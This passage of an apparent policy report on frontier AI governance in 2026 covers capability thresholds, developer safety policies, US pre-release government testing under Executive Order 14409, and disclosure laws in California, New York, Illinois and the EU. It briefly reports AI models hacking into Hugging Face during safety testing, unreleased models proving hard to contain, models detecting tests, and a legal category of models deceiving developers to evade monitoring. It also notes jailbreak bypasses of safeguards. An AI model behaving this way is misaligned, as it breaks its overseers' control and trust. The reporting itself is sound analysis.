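OpenAI's ratings have risen too. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, it announced it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. In November it rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical. AISI considers its own results consistent with the Critical rating for the two Astra models.

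Rules have changed more slowly than models' capabilities. AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a person. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. About fifteen months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks models could complete would have become about nine times as long in that period.

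The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frontier models' abilities as still "on trend", but even a steady trend like this soon makes a law out of date. The testers who spent five months building Zero Energy expected it to stay difficult for longer than it did. Running a test is cheap, at about $2,000 for twelve runs at the median cost. Designing one that the next model will not immediately pass takes much more time and expertise, so a government that relies on capability thresholds has to keep paying people to build new tests.

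Attackers do not need a frontier model to cause harm, though. In November the National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only known types of weakness, often with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Safety duties that apply only to frontier models would miss most of these attacks, and ordinary security work, such as installing updates, would probably do more to stop them.

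### Why biology is harder to judge

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models' safety filters were switched off.

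The trial found no significant benefit from using AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, though probably not a very large one.

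Computer-based tests are more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. A threshold based on such questions could trigger strict safeguards while a model is still little help in the laboratory.

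This creates a timing problem for regulators, because computer tests are quick but may exaggerate the danger, while laboratory trials are more realistic but slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested. Their result is good evidence against strict biology rules for mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about December 2026 models.

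Developers have responded with caution. OpenAI began preparing stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, it judged that even the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds.

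Such caution can hinder useful research, because most biologists who ask a model about viruses are trying to cure disease. It is easier to justify as a filter on a few dangerous topics than as a ban on the model.

### Safeguards that tighten by level

Access limits are usually the first safeguard. Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, approved defenders can use its mainstream models, and specially vetted teams can use more permissive ones for sensitive work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports about 2,000 approved organisations. Such tiers address a complaint from defenders, who found that models often refused to help with legitimate security work.

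*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover what developers must do as their models become more capable, but give little guidance on who may access those capabilities. It proposes using developers' existing thresholds and tests to assign users to tiers. This would make access more predictable for hospitals and small utilities, which now depend on each company's vetting.

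People can get around access limits. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to generate prompts that bypass the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Resellers can also give access to people who would fail the vetting.

Developers also have to protect a model's weights, since a thief could run the stolen model without any of its safeguards. After its August finding, OpenAI strengthened encryption, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and moved risky work into isolated environments. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. These measures apply before release, when a model is often least regulated, as Mehta points out. The extra checks slow a company's own researchers, but customers hardly notice them.

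Staged release gives defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and in August OpenAI delayed Astra while it gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of an older model, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. Developers of open-weight models cannot stage releases, but they can remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models, although further training might restore the lost ability.

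A halt is the most costly safeguard, but developers can limit it to the unsafe activity. OpenAI paused only the internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules, which costs a developer far less than a complete halt to training would.

### What happens when a threshold binds

A plan that looks strict while models are weak may not last once it would block a profitable model. Anthropic is the clearest example. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview six weeks later. There is no evidence that the old policy would have stopped that model, but the company gave up its commitment to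 pause as a last resort just as its models were becoming much more dangerous.

Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change to its safety policy, according to Firstpost. This is a familiar problem when a safety rule binds only one competitor. It is a reasonable argument for changing the policy, but it also supports a threshold that binds every frontier developer, because no company can be expected to keep such a promise alone.

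Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy requires regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. Some of the revisions therefore strengthened the policy.

Others are harder to assess. In May Anthropic reworded its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The old version covered models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording sounds more demanding. In November Anthropic found that Mythos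 5.2 fell short of the threshold, and outsiders could not tell whether it would also have fallen short under the old wording.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Evidence against the second view came in August, when OpenAI delayed Astra and restricted its own staff because a threshold applied. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting, so the threshold changed the terms of release but did not prevent it.

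Developers have both good and bad reasons to revise thresholds. One good reason is that they wrote the first versions before anyone had seen a model with these abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. Putting thresholds into a statute would stop a company from weakening them on its own, but would also make mistakes slow to correct. As a compromise, a regulator could set the thresholds and developers could rate each new model under both the old and the new wording, so that anyone could see whether a revision had changed the result.

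### Buffers and stress tests from bank regulation

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem, and they require banks to hold enough of their owners' money to absorb losses, with more for riskier loans. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international Basel III rules added further buffers. Mehta proposes a comparable system for the models that developers use internally. It would begin as a voluntary pilot and could later become law.

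Its main measure estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

exposure = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computation used in training, adjusted for how effectively the developer used it. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, or how many systems and people it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. A model with *C* = 1.2 × 10²⁶, *A* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.5 would have an exposure of 3 × 10²⁵. If its developer connected it to twice as many systems, its exposure would double and it would need a larger buffer. The buffer would consist of stricter isolation, more audits and slower deployment instead of money.

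Mehta's second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, weighted by their independence and access. For fully independent testers, an hour with full access to the model's internals would count as one hour, and an hour of sending it questions from outside would count as 0.2. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

The buffers would grow when abilities across the industry were rising quickly, as some bank buffers do when lending booms, and shrink in calmer periods. There would be no single fixed threshold for a developer to stay just below. Controls could also tighten at once if a test showed that a model had a dangerous capability. For stress tests, Mehta suggests exercises in which one team simulates a threat, such as an employee stealing a model, and another tries to detect and stop it. The organisers would measure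 how quickly the defenders reacted and adjust the buffers accordingly.

Like compute thresholds, the formula can underrate a model trained with relatively little compute. Even with full autonomy and reach, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could score no higher than 10²⁵, a third of the score in the example above. If its hacking skills were far better than its training compute suggested, only the separate capability test would detect them.

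Developers could also choose favourable values for autonomy and reach, much as banks have chosen favourable assumptions about their loans. The Basel rules limit this practice by counting a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. Mehta wants standard tables and outside audits to limit it among AI developers.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Inspectors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but they have no such accounts for a model's abilities. Credit booms last for years, while AI abilities can jump within weeks, leaving supervisors little time to decide. A central bank can also limit the damage by lending to a bank whose buffers fail, but there is no equivalent rescue once a dangerous model has spread.

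## Government testing before a model is released

Developers run most of the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and they have a commercial interest in the result. A government can check by running its own tests, but a bad result is most useful before the model is released. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the federal requirement that developers report test results, but by the summer of 2026 it was asking them for early access to their best models.

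### How the administration came to want early access

Axios (2025) reported in February 2025 that the administration was targeting the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in its mass firings of probationary staff. The institute's employees had not been invited to the Paris summit, where Vance had just said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

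The administration's mood changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what the model could do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which the defence secretary openly disdained. Some of the people behind the hands-off policy were also stepping away. Sacks had stopped working on AI day to day, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June.

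In early May the testing centre announced agreements to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's AI policy.

Officials then spent weeks arguing over how strict a wider programme should be and whether to make it compulsory. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but shelved it. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that this draft gave the government access for up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

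Ninety days of early access for government testers would delay a model's release only if they still needed the model after the developer would otherwise have released it, because they can work while the developer finishes its own safety checks. A full ninety-day delay would almost exactly equal the lead that the best American models had over open-weight ones in December.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

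The June order's rules on frontier models take up a single section of the text in the Federal Register. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials, but the decision is the NSA's.
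3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is over the threshold.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

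The 30 days in the order run before the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly states. Many summaries get this wrong. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) counts the 30 days back from the model's public release.

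Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. A common misreading counts the 30 days back from public release, which would have officials start on 2 October, a day after the banks and utilities. The order doesn't say how long only trusted partners can have the model, so the government could get it much more than 30 days before the public. The gap could also be shorter, since 30 days is the maximum and a developer may offer less or nothing.

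The order does not specify what happens if a test produces a worrying result, and it gives no official the power to delay a release or require a fix. The section ends by ruling out any reading that would "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This clause only stops officials from using the order's testing section as the basis for a licence. It does not forbid them to restrict a model under some other law, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. Another standard provision prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order, so a developer cannot rely on it in court.

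### What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Two disputes in June, before the process was ready, are the best evidence of how government testing affects a release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

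According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

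Anthropic had an incentive to play down the flaw, but others can easily repeat its comparison with weaker models. If the comparison is right, the government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people over something they could have done with an older one. The government had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could discover the technique. The Amazon method would presumably score low on added ability.

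OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a release, and quotes a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's centre ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

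OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the preview at the government's request. It objected to making this "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

| Model | Government's role | Effect on release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Tested safeguards before launch; imposed export controls on 12 June | Offline until 1 July, then back with a stricter filter |
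| Claude Mythos 5 | Imposed the same controls; approved some American users on 26 June | Offline, then a gradual return |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview and ran further tests | About 20 companies from 26 June, everyone from 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Had access before release | No reported delay |
| GPT-6 Astra | No reported request | OpenAI's own pause in August, phased release from 3 September |

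Government action delayed one major release and interrupted another. But the finished framework could not have caused either, because it did not exist until August and the controls on Anthropic came from a different area of law.

There is no public evidence that the framework has changed a release since then. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the August pause to safety protocols that the model had triggered, and *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) does not link the staged launch to the US government. OpenAI also pulled a release in late September after security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*), but no evidence connects that decision to a government request. Companies do not have to announce such requests, so other requests may have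 gone unreported.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed companies on the finished framework. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present.

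Most of what outsiders know comes from the June order, under which the framework should explain how a developer finds out whether a model is covered, what protections apply while officials have access, and how to choose trusted partners. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the companies also discussed open-weight models at the August meeting. It is unclear what anyone decided about them, or whether an allied government could be a trusted partner.

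The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office still declined to hand over key documents.

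Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which techniques worry the NSA. Attackers would probably gain less from knowing how a company applies, how long officials take, or whom the company can ask to reconsider a decision. The government could publish those rules and keep the benchmark classified.

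### Whether voluntary testing amounts to licensing

Critics on both sides of the AI regulation debate say the administration has created a licensing system while denying that it has. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, says the country has had informal licensing since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

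Their argument does not depend on the wording of the June order. A developer that refuses a request has to consider what else the government could do to it, and in June the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market in an afternoon. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later and complied, though it said it disliked the arrangement. If officials can approve a company's first customers one by one, and the company does not feel free to refuse, the result is close to a licence.

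An actual licensing law would at least have criteria, deadlines and probably a right of appeal. Without these safeguards, officials could favour one company over another and nobody could prove it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not know which companies the framework covers, what criteria it uses or who the trusted partners are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

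The secrecy may also favour established companies, a complaint Nolan (2026) reports from smaller laboratories. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach in the June order, and three leading developers saw a draft of the framework. A start-up without those contacts may not know that its next model is over the threshold, because the threshold is classified. It also has fewer people to send to Washington for two weeks of questions. Investors and customers might prefer a company that already knows how the process works.

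The government rejects this description. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had permission to release GPT-5.6, a White House official answered, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing is voluntary. On favouritism, another official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft.

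The reply is correct about the order, which contains no penalty for refusing, but it fits what happened in June less well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In those few weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI in practice needed the government's consent to release their models.

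The case is weaker for the months since. Google reported no restriction on the model it shared in July, and nobody is known to have refused a request under the framework, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did. The charge of favouritism is also unproven, since both companies that lost time in June were market leaders. Small developers may suffer from not knowing the rules, but there is no public example so far of one losing a launch or a customer as a result.

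In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Bills before Congress would make testing compulsory. Developers could no longer refuse it, but the bills could give them written rules to rely on.

### The American testing centre

The centre that tested GPT-5.6 has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at Biden's direction. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after their release. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it kept testing models. Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security"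 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

After Trump's order on the term "super intelligence" it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI's position is weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out its responsibilities, so a president or commerce secretary can change them at will. The June order does not mention CAISI. It gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security, and asks them only to consult the Commerce Department. According to BGR, the May draft had left Commerce out of the consultation. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6, presumably because it had the agreements with developers and the experience.

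In June 2026 officials told the government's AI-testing unit to stop publishing its reviews of models while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that the unit's director, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months in the job.

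By November there was still no permanent successor and the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same Associated Press investigation, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), found that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

There is a practical case for the centre reporting informally to the White House, which was already negotiating with developers and needs test results quickly to negotiate sensibly. The centre was never fully independent anyway, because the commerce secretary is a political appointee. But informal reporting leaves little record of who asked for what. If a political office wanted a favourable result for one company, or a bad one for a company it disliked, no law would protect the testers, and without published reports outsiders could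 not check the result against the evidence.

Developers have some influence over the testers too. Anthropic has promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and staff to work beside its evaluators. This helps a small office, but an agency that depends on a company's computers and experts may find it awkward to report problems with that company's models.

### How Britain's institute compares

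Britain founded its institute in the same month as the American one, and also dropped "safety" from the name, renaming it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Like the American centre, it relies on developers' consent and cannot block a release. It differs mostly in that it can do more and tells the public more. According to Transformer, the American centre would have to grow to reach AISI's level of funding. AISI also publishes detailed accounts of its tests, such as its December report on OpenAI's Astra models. These accounts include the conditions that made an attack easier, so outsiders can judge what a result means.

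AISI's weakness is that the leading developers are in another country. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before British officials did. The reason given was that they are "American companies".

If the two governments review a model one after the other, either AISI will have less time to test it before launch or the launch will be delayed. Letting both test at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, avoids that problem and provides a second opinion, which is more useful now that the American centre has stopped publishing its own assessments. AISI still has some access to new models, since it tested GPT-6.2 Astra either before its release or within weeks after it.

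### What tests before release miss

The June order covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking could fall below the threshold even if it gave expert help with a biological weapon or resisted its developer's control. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a move away from "AI safety", such as making models follow human values, and towards security against attack. Developers can volunteer more, and Anthropic has promised early access to models that materially advance abilities in any area relevant to national security, which would include biology.

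Thirty days is also too short for some tests. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, took eight weeks in the laboratory alone.

Even a long test cannot show that a safeguard will hold. Fable's testers found no method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous behaviour, but Amazon's researchers soon found one that unlocked a narrow range. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently prevent every bypass of its safeguards. Once a model is public, far more people try to break it than any government could employ, and they may combine it with tools that the testers never considered. Testing before release therefore needs to be paired with a quick way to report and fix flaws found afterwards. Recent models also often detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

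The government may also create a risk by collecting sensitive information in one place. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding details of models and their vulnerabilities would attract hackers.

The largest gap is for models that a company keeps for itself. If a developer doesn't plan to release a model to trusted partners, the June order's 30-day period never begins. The developer may still ask whether the model is over the threshold but is not required to, and the order does not provide for government access if only the company's own staff will use the model.

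Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from criminals who rely on public access, but someone could still steal the weights, and a model could still do damage through the systems that staff connect it to.

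In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed three breaches by its own models, and Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Nolan reports that these breaches occurred during safety testing. A government review shortly before release cannot prevent such accidents, because they can happen as soon as a developer starts testing a model.

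Stricter checks on release could lead companies to make more internal use of models the government hasn't tested. A developer that expects a long review may keep a model in-house and use it to build the next one, gaining much of the benefit without showing the model to anyone outside. A rule could avoid this by requiring tests before a company uses a powerful model internally, whether or not it intends to sell it.

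## Published safety plans and incident reports required by law

A disclosure law means less work for officials than government testing does, because they don't have to examine any model. It is more demanding for developers, who cannot refuse to take part. They have to publish a plan for keeping their models safe, follow it and report serious incidents. In early December 2026, California's SB 53 was the only American law in force that required all three of frontier developers.

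### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each release and to report serious incidents, and it prohibits them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also have a safety framework.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Three concern capability thresholds: how the developer defines and tests for them, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Six others are the protection of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, the use of national or international standards, the response to incidents, internal governance, and the criteria for updating the framework. The tenth is the risk from the developer's own use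 of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

SB 53 only requires a company to describe its use of outside assessors, so a company could write that it seldom uses them and still comply. But a large developer that breaks a commitment it has published violates the law. The developer may change its framework without anyone's approval if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent a change like Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

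| Duty | Who must comply | When | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Release report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before release | The public |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
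| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

A smaller developer's release report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Leading companies already publish long "system cards" with their new models, and these count as release reports. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years.

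The summaries of internal risk are the law's main way of addressing models that never reach the public, but they have two weaknesses. First, SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" but sets no minimum for how thorough the assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty of this kind rewards companies for assessing less. Second, the summaries are confidential. The emergency office must restrict them to staff who need to see them, and the clause that lets the office pass incident reports to the federal government does not mention the summaries.

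The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

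The developer of the world's most capable model would therefore not have to report the theft of its weights unless the theft led to an injury.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

California does not inspect frontier developers, so it relies heavily on insiders to report problems. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause for the report, and may make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

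The rules of proof favour the employee. An employee who sues has to show only that the report was probably one reason for the company's retaliation. The company must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

But few people qualify, because SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53's list of permitted recipients also leaves out journalists and outside safety testers.

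Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would break the law without risking this fine.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version stays close to California's law, and Morrison Foerster expects this to make compliance in several states easier (*New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

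The main difference is the reporting deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will evaluate large developers and can make rules, so New York may be able to settle some unclear points without passing another law. The office will share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

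The shorter deadline won't help if an incident falls outside the definition, and New York has adopted California's definition word for word. New York's original bill would also have covered incidents that had not yet caused harm, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law also defines an incident the same way. Whistleblower protection begins in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

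### The European Union's duties and the Digital Omnibus

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from hackers and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

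The Act requires these reports "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to send a first report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

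Developers that follow the code send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish, at most, summaries. California relies more on the public to read what companies release. The AI Office can demand documents, whereas SB 53 gives California's emergency office no such power. A European fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

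Europe has also been easing some of its AI rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the Union's digital laws. Its AI section would postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The proposal would also give providers of existing image and text generators more time to mark output as artificial, and extend some concessions for small businesses to medium-sized ones.

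It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its power to enforce them in August 2026, as scheduled. The Commission therefore tried to relieve the many companies that use or sell ordinary AI products while holding the few frontier developers to their duties. US federal deregulation has so far lacked this combination. It is too early to say how well the European version works, since enforcement has just begun.

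### The Hugging Face breach

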